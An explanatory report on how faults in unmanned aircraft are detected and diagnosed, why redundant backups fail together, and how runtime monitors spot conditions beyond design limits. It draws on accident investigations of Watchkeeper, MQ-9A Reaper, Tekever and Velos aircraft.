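When a four-propeller aircraft weighing 8 kilograms hovers, each motor has to lift 2 kilograms. If each motor can lift 4 kilograms at full power, it runs at 50 per cent. If one motor gradually loses thrust, the autopilot raises its command to compensate. The command is 56 per cent when the motor has lost 10 per cent of its thrust, and 71 per cent when it has lost 30 per cent. When the motor has lost half its thrust, the command reaches 100 per cent, and any further loss tips the aircraft over. Because the aircraft stays level until then, a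 monitor that measures only tilt would give no warning.

A monitor of motor commands would detect a failing motor sooner, but a high command on one side can have other causes. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) describes how an autopilot continually adjusts the motors when a load shifts the aircraft's centre of mass. A parcel that has slid to one side can therefore produce motor commands much like those caused by a failing motor.

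Some newer controllers go further and try to remove the effects of a fault. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) describes software that estimates the size of a sensor or motor fault and subtracts it before it can affect the flight. Once the estimates match the real faults, the aircraft behaves as if nothing were wrong. The estimate is itself a measurement of the fault, so this need not make diagnosis harder. But someone has to record the estimate and set a limit at which the aircraft stops flying, or a motor could wear out unnoticed while the aircraft flies normally.

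Other faults come and go. A weak battery may pass every check on the ground, but its voltage may then drop during a hard climb. Kabaoglu and Sariel warn that such a drop can restart the autopilot or the satellite navigation receiver in mid-flight. A few seconds later, everything works again. If an intermittent fault appears on average once in ten flight hours, a one-hour test flight has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Monitors can also miss intermittent faults, because many are designed to ignore brief disturbances to avoid false alarms. A monitor that waits half a second before raising an alarm will miss a loose connector that interrupts a signal for a fifth of a second.

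A fault can also show up in a different part of the aircraft from where it began. On 29 March 2025, one of 540 small aircraft flying as a swarm at Durham climbed out of its permitted area to 196 metres. Its motors cut out automatically, and it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the zone the operator had kept clear. According to the AAIB, the operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had led to wrong estimates of position and height. Kabaoglu and Sariel found mechanical and electrical problems so similar in flight data that they put both into a single class.

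One fault may set off several alarms, none of which identifies it. A Velos V3, an unmanned aircraft, crashed in south Wales on 17 March 2025 after its pilot interrupted an automatic landing to resume the planned route. The aircraft then changed flight mode without a command, according to AAIB's *Velos V3* (2026), and the control unit displayed messages about a failed mode change, an incomplete motor run-up, a possible loss of thrust and inconsistent velocity readings. The mode changed again and the aircraft dropped to the ground. It was on its first flight with a newly fitted transponder, a radio that broadcasts its position to other aircraft. Someone who took the thrust warning at face value would have examined a motor, but the AAIB considers it likely that the transponder contributed to interference, which fed false inputs to the flight controls.

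Software can sometimes narrow down the cause by testing the controls in flight. *SMAC-FDI*, a fault detection system for small aircraft, does this when a residual suggests that an actuator (a device that moves a control surface) has failed. It sends test signals to the controls and checks for the response that a faulty actuator would give. This can distinguish causes that look the same in steady flight, but it takes time and disturbs an aircraft that may already be difficult to keep in the air.

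### How well does automatic diagnosis work?

Many researchers now train software to recognise faults from examples. Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction*, report some of the best results on a real aircraft. They flew a six-rotor aircraft over an open field with between 5 and 20 per cent cut off the blades of one rotor at a time. A neural network took in ten seconds of flight data at a time, covering position, tilt, speed, rotation and the speeds of all six motors. It correctly identified the damaged rotor more than 99 per cent of the time. In 96 per cent of the test samples, it estimated the damage to every rotor to within one percentage point.

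The test was easier than a working flight would be. The wind was calm, the researchers had balanced the cut propellers to reduce vibration, and the network had been trained on the same levels of damage. The way they divided the data probably made the test easier too. They used a sliding window to split each recording into ten-second segments, then assigned the segments at random to training or testing. Neighbouring segments can share most of their data, so some test segments may have been nearly identical to training segments. Testing on whole flights left out of training would have been stricter. Sarker and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the network in wind and on kinds of damage not used in training.

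Fault-diagnosis software often performs worse on a real aircraft than in simulation. Sarker and colleagues cite two examples. A network by Tong and colleagues located a damaged propeller more than 99 per cent of the time in simulation but only 76.3 per cent in real indoor flights. Results for a system by Sadhu and colleagues fell from 93–99 per cent to 85–88 per cent.

Even on real flight data, small faults are hard to tell from normal variation. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) uses statistical tests from particle physics to detect slightly chipped propeller blades. When its method caught 80 per cent of the damage, it also raised false alarms on 20.4 per cent of healthy data. Three other methods did worse, with false alarm rates between 41.9 and 71.3 per cent. When the new method caught 95 per cent of the damage, its false alarm rate rose to 69.4 per cent. The paper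 also reports that the system detects 93 per cent of the larger chips with 5 per cent false alarms, a far better result that is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

The paper argues that a false alarm rate of about 20 per cent is acceptable in a monitoring system, because missing a fault is worse than checking a healthy aircraft. That rate is reasonable if an alarm prompts a mechanic to inspect the propeller after landing, but far too high if each alarm makes the aircraft abandon its flight.

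A shortage of examples limits all this work. *TGTV* (2026) analyses 47 flights from ALFA, a public collection of real fixed-wing flights, and 36 of them have faults. The labels mark 23 engine faults and eight faults in the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, but only four in the rudder and two in the elevator, which pitches the nose up or down. Training software on one elevator fault leaves only one to test it on. RFlyMAD, a similar collection for multirotors, includes real flights, but most of its data come from simulation, according to *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026).

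Kabaoglu and Sariel instead collected only problems that arose by themselves. Their dataset contains 1,396 real flights by six configurations of four-propeller aircraft. They explain that such data are rare because it may take hundreds of flights to encounter one natural anomaly, and reproducing one on purpose can be dangerous. The flights total just over 52 hours, averaging about two and a quarter minutes each, and most took place indoors.

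Annotators labeled the stretches that looked abnormal in plots of the recorded data, but did not claim to have found exactly where each anomaly began or ended. A label such as "altitude anomaly" describes a symptom that several different faults could have produced. To measure how often software finds the true cause of a natural fault, researchers would need a mechanic to open up the aircraft afterwards and confirm what had broken.

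### What investigators can recover

After a crash, investigators look for that confirmation in the recordings and the wreckage. In three recent losses, one or the other was missing:

| Accident | Established | Inferred | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tekever AR3, March 2025 | The aircraft suddenly pitched down and banked | A servo failed | Record of servo positions |
| MQ-9A, December 2024 | The propeller separated from the engine's drive | A worn ring let a coupling fail | Wreckage |
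| MQ-9A, August 2025 | The engine lost its fuel flow with fuel still in the tanks | A damaged wire closed a valve | Original engine parts |

A Tekever AR3, a small winged aircraft, was on a training flight at Aberporth in Wales on 19 March 2025. After 19 minutes in good weather, it pitched down, banked sharply and hit the ground inside the airport boundary. AAIB's *Tekever AR3* (2025) reports that the manufacturer concluded the most probable cause was the failure of a servo, a small motor that moves a control surface. The aircraft recorded the position the autopilot commanded for each servo, but not the position the servo reached.

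Suppose the recording shows a demand for 5 degrees of upward elevator just before the dive. If the servo had moved to 20 degrees down, investigators would suspect the servo. If it had moved to 5 degrees up, they would look at the linkage, the structure or the airflow instead. With only the demand on record, they cannot rule out either case. The manufacturer plans to record feedback from every servo, which would help distinguish many of these causes. However, a sensor inside the servo could still show the correct position after the rod connecting the servo to the control surface had snapped.

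An aircraft can also miss a brief fault if it records data too infrequently. If it saves one reading per second, it has only a one-in-five chance of capturing an interruption that lasts a fifth of a second. The recording also has to survive. Fire destroyed the Velos V3, but investigators recovered flight data from the control unit on the ground. A copy on the ground can contain only the data sent over the radio link, so it stops if the link is lost.

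When an aircraft falls into the sea, investigators may have only data logs to work from. Searchers never found the main wreckage of the Watchkeeper WK043, and the American military did not recover an MQ-9A Reaper that crashed in the Mediterranean on 16 December 2024. A crew in Missouri was flying the Reaper, a large surveillance and strike aircraft with a single propeller. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025) reconstructs the crash from data logs.

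At 17:00:18, the engine's torque, the twisting force that drives the propeller, fell from normal to zero within a second. Five seconds later, a warning indicated that the electronic engine controller was faulty and had switched to its backup mode. The crew moved the throttle to full power, but this had no effect. They then tested several reasonable explanations, all of which were wrong. They ran the checklists for a failed engine controller and a failed torque gauge, scanned the aircraft for structural damage, and exchanged workstations in case the fault was in the one controlling the aircraft.

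Almost 16 minutes after the loss of torque, a sensor detected metal in the engine oil. The crew ran the engine failure checklist, decided against a restart and shut the engine down. They ditched the aircraft in the sea about five minutes later. A faster diagnosis would probably not have saved the aircraft, since it was too far from a suitable airfield to glide there and a restart could not have reconnected the propeller.

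The logs gave investigators strong evidence that the propeller had come loose from the engine. Two electronic units had recorded different engine speeds, both accurate, which would otherwise be impossible. But the logs could not show which part had failed. General Atomics, which builds the Reaper, thought a retaining ring had most likely worn out and allowed a coupling in the drive to slip apart. It identified four other parts whose failure would have left the same traces, but considered them unlikely causes because the ring had a long history of failing and they had none.

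The investigators reasoned as in the example of the unexpected turn, but they had no evidence like the compass to separate the candidates, so they had to rely on how often each part had failed before. The board concluded that the coupling assembly had failed but declined to name the ring as the definitive cause. It did not connect the crash with a metal warning that the engine had triggered in July 2024. Mechanics had completed the required inspections after that warning, and it did not return in 618 flight hours between August and December.

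Another Reaper lost its engine on 31 August 2025, 19 hours into its first flight after an engine change. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, signed in August 2026, says that fuel flow jumped from 163 to 280 pounds an hour (74 to 127 kilograms) and torque dropped to zero. Two automatic and two manual restarts failed. The crew made a forced landing in the desert, close enough for the military to reach the wreckage and remove sensitive equipment. The military then demolished the rest on site, and nobody examined the original engine parts.

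The board gives the cause as a chafed wire inside the fuel control unit, the device that meters fuel to the engine. Its argument has three steps, and each is weaker than the one before:

1. The engine stopped for lack of fuel. The logs show this, and they also show that the tanks still held fuel.
2. A shutoff valve had closed without a command. General Atomics closed such a valve suddenly in its laboratory and reproduced the spike in fuel flow seen in the logs.
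3. A damaged wire had sent the valve the voltage that closed it. Wires in these units had chafed before, and Honeywell, the engine's maker, had once seen a wire short-circuit and spark during a test. The aircraft's logs also recorded the failure of a speed sensor in the same unit.

The laboratory test supports the conclusion that the valve closed, but it does not show why, because the engineers did not reproduce the failure by damaging a wire. The report is also inconsistent about the fuel flow after the spike, which settles at 235 pounds an hour in one passage and falls to zero in another. A damaged wire remains a plausible cause, particularly since Honeywell's standard inspection does not include removing the unit's top cover and could have missed the damage.

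The board needed only a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that its explanation had to be more likely than not. An earlier board, investigating a similar loss of fuel flow on a Reaper in November 2023, was more cautious. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9A abbreviated accident investigation report released*, it traced the failure to the fuel control unit but called the specific cause undetermined because nobody had recovered the aircraft. The later board had no original parts either, but it had additional evidence from the laboratory test, the sensor fault and the history of similar wires. Given that evidence, it is sensible for mechanics to check other fuel control units for chafed wires, but if they found none, the cause of the crash would be open again.

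## Why do backups fail together?

Each of the two Reapers had a single engine, so an engine failure was enough to lose the aircraft. The usual remedy is redundancy, which works well if the duplicate parts fail separately. But they often fail together, and sometimes the backup has stopped working long before anyone needs it.

### Two copies, three copies and different copies

The simplest form of redundancy, a main part and a spare, protects against obvious breakdowns, such as a computer that goes silent. If two running computers disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. That is enough for a system that can stop or do without the function. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe railway signals around Gothenburg that turn red if two programs give different results, and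 the Airbus A310, whose two programs for the flaps and slats disconnect if they disagree for too long, because the crew can land without them. A multirotor needs its flight control to stay in the air, so it cannot disconnect it when two computers disagree.

With three copies of a sensor, a voter can reject one bad reading by taking the middle value. If three barometers give heights of 60, 61 and 95 metres, the voter uses 61 and the faulty reading does no harm. But if water gets into two of the barometers and they read 95 and 96, the voter uses 95 and discards the only good reading.

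Identical copies also share any flaw in their design. A dissimilar backup avoids this by doing the same job in a different way, as when satellite navigation provides a check on a barometer or a simple controller can take over from a complex one. Engineers have to develop and test both designs, and the backup often performs less well. A dissimilar backup also gives no protection against a mistaken requirement. If three teams had each correctly programmed Watchkeeper's touchdown rule, all three computers would have pushed the nose down in mid-air.

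For a small aircraft, the main drawback of carrying backups is their weight. With the same propellers, the power needed to hover rises roughly with weight to the power of 1.5. Suppose an 8-kilogram multirotor can hover for 30 minutes. A second autopilot with its own sensors, power supply and wiring might add 400 grams, which raises the power needed by about 8 per cent and cuts the flight to 28 minutes. Adding a 2-kilogram reserve battery instead would cut it to about 21 minutes. Splitting the original battery into two halves adds little weight, but each half must be able to supply all the motors, and after a failure only half the energy is left, which may be enough to land but not to get home.

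### The beta factor

Suppose a flight computer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If two such computers fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

Common-cause failures undermine this calculation. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* quotes the nuclear industry's definition: two or more parts are in a failed state at or near the same time as a direct result of a shared cause. Two autopilots on a small aircraft might share a battery, an overheated compartment, a vibrating frame or a software bug.

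Engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta factor, the fraction of a part's failures that affect every copy at once. If it is 5 per cent, the probability that both computers fail together from a shared cause is 0.05 × 1 in 10,000, or 5 in a million per hour. The other 95 per cent of failures are independent and add about 9 in a billion. The pair is therefore about 500 times as likely to fail as in the first calculation.

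| Arrangement | Losses per billion hours if all failures are independent | Losses per billion hours if 5% strike every copy |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Two, either of which can fly the aircraft | 10 | 5,009 |
| Three, any of which can fly the aircraft | 0.001 | 5,000 |
| Three with a majority vote | 30 | 5,027 |

Adding a third identical computer barely helps, and with a majority vote the result is slightly worse than for the ideal pair, because any two failures leave the voter without a majority. Cutting the shared fraction of failures from 5 per cent to 1 would reduce the pair's losses to about 1,010 per billion hours. Making each computer ten times as reliable, with the same shared fraction, would reduce them to about 500. Designers with a few hundred grams to spare would usually do better to give two computers separate power supplies than to add a third computer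 on the same supply.

The table assumes that the switch between computers always works. If it fails to bring in the spare 1 time in 100, that adds 1,000 losses per billion hours, 100 times the figure for an independent pair. A switch can also change over when nothing is wrong. Knight and Leveson point out that the parts added for redundancy can make a system less reliable overall.

The beta factor is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every copy. Vibration that breaks two autopilots might spare a third on softer mountings, which would make the third worth more than the table shows. The 5 per cent is also hard to measure because double failures are rare, so engineers commonly estimate it by scoring a design against a checklist that includes how well the copies are separated.

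### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

Copies of a program contain the same bugs, so they fail at the same moment when given the same input, whereas hardware copies wear out at different times. *N*-version programming tries to solve this by having several teams write separate programs from one specification, with a voter to choose between their outputs. The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports a NASA-led study, cautions that software design mistakes may not be independent in the way engineers expect hardware wear to be.

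Knight and Leveson tested the assumption. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write programs that decided from radar reflections whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. The students produced 27 versions, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine.

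The researchers then ran every version on one million simulated inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version counted as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together.

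*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives later figures from the same experiment. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million (a rate of 0.0007), and a group of three, counted as failing when a majority of its versions failed, did so on about 40 per million. If the versions had failed independently, the figure for three would have been about 3 × 0.0007², or 1.5 per million. Voting therefore made the software about 17 times more reliable, but with independent failures it would have been nearly 500 times more reliable.

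*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines in detail the faults that caused programs to fail together. Many of these faults looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs, but the same difficult inputs exposed them. The programmers had not simply copied one another's errors. When asked in a questionnaire which parts of the problem they had found hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

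The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of *N*-version programming, and three of his former students. As Knight and Leveson quote them, the critics objected that the student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had found very few identical faults in different versions. They argued that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered use.

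Knight and Leveson replied that their students' programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They cited the NASA study, which used 20 versions and a development method close to UCLA's. One of their critics, John Kelly, took part in that study, which also rejected independence. The excess of failures was smaller there. By the same rough calculation, groups of three failed about twice as often as independence would predict.

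Another disagreement concerned what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors, since otherwise the voter finds no majority and produces no answer. The Gothenburg signals could turn red when there was no answer, but an aircraft's motors would still need a command.

Knight and Leveson are more convincing than their critics about independence itself, which is all they claimed to have tested. The critics are right that student programs can't be used to estimate a beta factor for professional ones. Better methods might reduce shared errors, but Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

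The technique used to be limited mostly to safety-critical systems because it was expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models can write many versions cheaply. Versions from a single model may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did, since they all come from the same training.

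### When one part sends two different answers

Voting can also fail when only one computer is faulty. Suppose three flight computers, A, B and C, decide by majority whether to land. The battery is close to its limit, and slightly different measurements lead A to vote for landing and B for continuing. C is faulty and sends "land" to A and "continue" to B. A then counts two votes for landing and B counts two for continuing, so the two healthy computers send opposite commands.

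Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are disloyal. In electronics, the fault can occur without any intent, since a damaged circuit may put out a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2003), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, describe a series of incidents in digital controls that almost led to the grounding of a major type of airliner.

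If A and B compared the messages they received from C, A would see that its copy differed from B's, but it could not tell whether C had sent two different votes or B had passed on the wrong one. Adding a fourth computer, D, resolves this. A, B and D each forward the vote they received from C, so all three hold the same set of copies. They take the majority of those copies as C's vote, and then they all count the same total, with a fixed rule for ties.

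According to Technovelty's *Investigating Byzantine Failure*, tolerating *n* Byzantine faults requires 3*n* + 1 computers, 2*n* + 1 independent communication channels and *n* + 1 rounds of messages. Tolerating one fault therefore requires four computers, three channels and two rounds. Digital signatures can reduce the number of computers, because a computer that forwards a signed message cannot alter it undetected.

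The extra messages also take time. According to *IGOR*, by Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues, spacecraft and aircraft commonly use computers that tolerate Byzantine faults, but these computers must agree on sensor data before acting, which delays every calculation and makes control less precise. If a multirotor's control loop runs 400 times a second, each cycle lasts 2.5 milliseconds. Two rounds of messages at half a millisecond each would take up 40 per cent of each cycle.

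### A backup that never left the ground

Watchkeeper WK043 had two backups for its flight computer. A single replaceable unit housed two identical computers, Side A and Side B, each with its own memory and power system. Side A normally flew the aircraft while Side B processed the same inputs, ready to take over. If both failed, a third layer was designed to hold the aircraft straight and level until the computer reset.

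The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) describes how all three layers failed to save the aircraft on 24 March 2017. About 25 minutes before take-off from West Wales Airport, a technician radioed the crew two fault codes, which together meant that Side B had no connection to either of the aircraft's data links. An instructor said the codes were normal. The technician believed the crew had a list of acceptable codes, and neither he nor the crew thought they were taking responsibility for flying despite the codes.

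The take-off command therefore reached only Side A. Side B stayed in standby, the mode for an aircraft on the ground. Eleven minutes into the flight, the crew began to receive warnings about the engine. Its reported speed jumped between zero and more than 12,000 revolutions per minute within milliseconds, which no real engine could do. The crew turned the aircraft towards an emergency point over the sea and worked through their reference cards as 21 messages appeared in nine minutes.

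At 10:55 the monitor switched control from Side A to Side B. Side B was still in ground mode, so it commanded idle throttle and neutral controls and did nothing to keep the aircraft level. WK043 rolled and spiralled down, and its last data arrived at 10:56:43.

The monitor never called on the third layer because it had no sign that Side B had failed. Each side sent the monitor a regular "stay alive" signal, which showed that the computer was running but did not include its flight mode.

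The investigators are sure of Side B's part in the crash. Recorded data show that it was in standby when it took over, and data from earlier flights show the same pattern. When only one of the two codes was present, Side B still had a working link and followed Side A normally, but when both were present, it stayed in standby for the whole flight.

The reason for the switch from Side A is much less certain. Investigators never recovered the computer, so they worked by elimination. They ruled out the four conditions that would trigger a switch by design, then a software fault, a faulty monitor relay and a loss of input power. That left a hardware failure, probably of a fuse or capacitor. Thales and Elbit Systems, which supplied the aircraft, had found that some of these parts did not meet their reliability requirements, and five of 40 failed units had an open circuit. The panel accepted this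 explanation only "on the balance of probabilities". It had dismissed several other causes because the data contained no matching warning, but the data contained no warning of a hardware failure either. The panel also could not explain the false engine speeds or connect them with the switch.

Side B was unusable before take-off. Side A failed later, and this evidence suggests that the cause was different. Hidden failures like Side B's can cause more losses than common-cause failures. The panel had full data for 80 flights from West Wales, and Side B was in standby on 25 of them (31 per cent). If the main computer fails once in 10,000 hours and has no usable spare on 31 per cent of flights, about 31,000 aircraft are lost per billion hours. That is about six times the figure for the pair with a 5 per cent beta factor.

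People had known about the codes for four years. A maintenance procedure issued in August 2013 told technicians to replace the computer and the data terminal if the codes persisted, but the panel found no evidence that anyone at West Wales knew of or followed it. In 2014 a reply to an earlier fault report said that either code was acceptable and that the fault would clear once Side B took control. It did not say whether both codes together were acceptable. WK043 showed both 12 times between 14 February and the day it crashed. Side A kept working on all the earlier flights, so none of them revealed that the backup was missing.

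The panel recommended a redesign that would check whether the spare side was in the right mode and able to fly the aircraft. It also found that the official safety assessment focused on the software in individual units and left out how little the monitor could detect.

### Eighteen minutes at Lydd

A backup can also cause the failure it is there to prevent. On 14 February 2025, a twin-engined Tekever AR5, G-TEKG, was flying from Lydd Airport in Kent when its ground station began to lose power. The station drew its mains electricity through an uninterruptible power supply, a battery unit that takes over if the mains fails. Although the mains was still working, the unit's own input had tripped, probably when someone disconnected a laptop's power supply, and the battery was running down.

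An alarm sounded, and the crew started a petrol generator. They connected it to the same battery unit, which still registered no incoming power and had less than six minutes of charge left. The mains and the generator were both working, but both ran through the unit's tripped circuit breaker. The AAIB (2025) reports that resetting the breaker would have solved the problem, as would plugging the station directly into either source.

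They declared an urgent situation to air traffic control and fetched another battery unit from a neighbouring station. Unlabelled plugs slowed the changeover. Eighteen minutes after the trouble began, they had limited emergency control of the aircraft. They decided not to try to restore the rest, because they risked losing the control they had, and landed the aircraft safely.

G-TEKG could return to base automatically if it lost its link. But it was still receiving a "heartbeat" signal from the ground, even though the control systems there were down, so it flew a holding pattern instead. Like WK043's monitor, it responded to a signal that did not show whether the equipment behind it could do its job. The holding pattern did no harm that morning, but it would have continued until the heartbeat stopped, the crew regained control or the fuel ran out.

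This account relies on the pilot's report and the operator's investigation, and the operator only believes that the laptop tripped the supply. The operator has since fitted a longer-lasting battery supply, labelled the cables, improved the wiring diagrams and updated its procedures. The new battery supply gives a crew more time to find a tripped breaker, but the AAIB lists no change to the heartbeat that kept the aircraft from returning by itself.

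## How can an aircraft tell that conditions have left its design limits?

The aircraft at Lydd was sound, and a tripped breaker on the ground caused the trouble. An aircraft can also get into difficulty with no fault anywhere when it flies into conditions it was not built for. Designers build and test an aircraft for a certain range of weather, sensor quality, loading, locations and traffic. These are its design limits, which engineers also call the operational design domain. Nobody has checked how the aircraft behaves outside them, so it may fly normally or it may crash even though no part has failed.

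### Limits with and without a sensor

Temperature and battery charge are easy to monitor because sensors measure them more or less directly. In *SafeDrones*, Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues (2022) monitored both on a four-rotor aircraft that inspects power lines. Once a second, their software read the battery level and the temperature of the onboard processor and updated its estimate of the chance that the aircraft would fail.

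For the processor, Aslansefat and colleagues used the Arrhenius equation, which relates wear to heat. It divides the expected lifetime by e^((E/k)(1/T₀ − 1/T)), where T is the actual temperature and T₀ a reference temperature, both in kelvin, E is an energy that depends on how the part wears out, and k is Boltzmann's constant. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for electronics, a processor at 80°C wears out about eight times as fast as one at 50°C. The software called for an emergency landing when the estimated chance of failure passed 90 per cent. Over a town, waiting until then would be far too late, but the researchers note that the threshold can vary with the mission.

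An aircraft in flight cannot measure wind directly, so the autopilot calculates it by subtracting the aircraft's velocity through the air from its velocity over the ground. If the aircraft flies straight into the wind at an airspeed of 30 metres per second and covers the ground at 18, the wind is 12. If the airspeed sensor wrongly reads 40, the calculated wind is 22, and the aircraft may abandon its flight unnecessarily.

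Icing also has to be inferred. Watchkeeper reported possible icing when the humidity was above 95 per cent and the temperature below 2°C. For its two higher warning levels, it used a probe that collects ice. The computer used the aircraft's airspeed and the rate at which ice built up to estimate how much liquid water the cloud contained, then compared the estimate with a stored table. A wrong airspeed would therefore also distort the icing warning.

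Satellite navigation poses a similar problem. A receiver can count the satellites it is using, and Watchkeeper warned its crew when it had fewer than three or when its two receivers disagreed. But signals that bounce off buildings can give a wrong position even when many satellites are in view.

Designers can equip an aircraft to detect a condition only if they have thought of it. Amazon encountered one that nobody had anticipated when its MK30, a six-propeller delivery aircraft, began flying in the Arizona desert. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the company became concerned that dust was interfering with the sensors that measure height, and suspended deliveries in January 2025 to deal with the problem.

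### What each kind of monitor can notice

The simplest monitor compares one reading with a fixed threshold. It needs little computing power, is easy to test, and raises alarms that are easy to explain. But it cannot detect a wrong reading that falls within the limits, and it does not account for combinations of conditions. An aircraft may be able to get home with a strong wind, a heavy load or a half-empty battery, but not with all three.

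Comparing sensors to catch a single faulty reading can also reveal a change in conditions, as when cloud makes a laser and a barometer give different heights. This fails when the conditions cause similar errors in most of the sensors, as when the dry barometer's reading was rejected because it differed from those of the two wet ones.

Comparing the aircraft's motion with a mathematical model can reveal conditions that nobody listed in advance. Suppose the model predicts that cruising at a certain speed needs 55 per cent throttle, but the aircraft is using 70. Ice on the wings, a torn wing covering or an unrecorded load could explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the difference is evidence that the aircraft is unlike the one its designers tested. The comparison cannot detect dangers that do not affect the aircraft's motion, such as a crowd gathering on the landing site.

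Learned software needs a different check because a neural network trained to find landing spots in summer photographs will still produce an answer when given an image of snow, and it may give that answer a high score. Engineers call such an input "out of distribution", meaning it is unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes detectors that continuously compare incoming data with the training data. These detectors must identify both single unusual inputs and slow shifts, in which each image looks ordinary but the average changes, for example as leaves fall.

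One common detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar inputs. It rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large error is a warning. Another method measures how far a new image lies from its nearest neighbours among the training images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to camera-based landing, cites a version of this method.

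These detectors measure unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to danger. A field with a bright pink tent in one corner may be unlike anything in the training set and still be a good place to land, while a familiar-looking field may have a wire across it that is too thin for the camera to resolve. The comparison with the training set also becomes outdated. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes change in the operating environment over time as almost certain. It suggests that engineers should respond to a detected shift by retraining both the learned software and its detector, and by revising the safety case, the documented argument that the aircraft is safe enough.

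### How water in two tubes brought down WK042

Watchkeeper WK042 crashed into Cardigan Bay on 3 February 2017, although it had fixed thresholds, cross-checked sensors and a motion model. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018) attributes the crash to liquid water in an airspeed probe and concludes that no ice had built up on the aircraft. Some accounts blame ice in the probe instead, since the flight was meant to test the aircraft's de-icing system.

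WK042 took off from West Wales Airport at 10:07 and climbed in steps through cloud to 8,800 feet (2,700 metres), looking for ice. Its computer never reported icing conditions, although the panel thought the air had probably met the definition of possible icing. At about 10:50 the calculated wind reached the aircraft's listed limit of 45 knots (23 metres per second), so the crew began a descent. The condition that mattered, however, was the long time the aircraft had spent in cloud, followed by sleet and rain on the way down. Even after the accident, the panel could not say how long would have been safe.

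An airspeed probe, or pitot tube, is an open tube that faces forwards, so oncoming air raises the pressure inside. The computer subtracts the pressure of the surrounding air and calculates the airspeed from the difference. WK042 had two probes of different designs, both heated. The panel believed that the heaters evaporated droplets that entered the tubes, but that the vapour then condensed in unheated parts further back and blocked the tubes.

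| Time | What the computer reported | What the panel concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Some pressure readings rejected, for 14 seconds | Water had entered a probe and the heaters soon cleared it |
| About 11:00 | Wind up from 37 to 53 knots and round by 73 degrees, in 27 seconds | The wind had not changed like this; the airspeed was false |
| 11:02 | First emergency manoeuvre to prevent a stall | The computer responded correctly to unreliable data |
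| 11:11 | All four pressure readings rejected | Water was blocking the probes |
| 11:12 | Rough weather suspected | Almost certainly a false warning, caused by the false airspeed |
| 11:15 | Airspeed well above the stall | The aircraft had stalled |

A blocked tube traps the pressure inside it, so the airspeed reading starts to change with height. At 60 knots (31 metres per second), the oncoming air adds about 580 pascals to the pressure in the tube. Climbing 60 metres lowers the surrounding pressure by about 650 pascals. If the tube is completely blocked, the difference between the trapped and surrounding pressures grows from 580 to 1,230 pascals, and the reading rises to about 87 knots although the aircraft has not sped up. Descending 60 metres instead takes the reading to zero. WK042's errors were probably smaller, because the water moved about and the computer averaged several readings.

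The autopilot turned these errors into climbs and dives. When the airspeed read too high, it reduced power and raised the nose. The aircraft slowed and climbed, which pushed the false reading higher still. Then the water shifted, or the computer rejected the bad reading, and the airspeed reading suddenly dropped. The autopilot added power and lowered the nose, the aircraft descended, and the cycle began again. Each cycle lasted about 27 seconds, during which the aircraft gained and lost about 60 metres. The cycles continued for roughly ten minutes.

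The panel worked out WK042's actual airspeed by combining its satellite track with wind measurements from a weather radar. The aircraft had repeatedly exceeded its maximum speed of 85 knots and come close to its stalling speed of 43. In the last cycle it slowed to below 43 knots while the computer was using a much higher airspeed, so the autopilot neither added enough power nor started an emergency manoeuvre. The left wing dropped by more than 70 degrees and the aircraft fell into the sea. The left tail surface had probably jammed or been damaged a few minutes earlier, and the panel could not rule out that this contributed.

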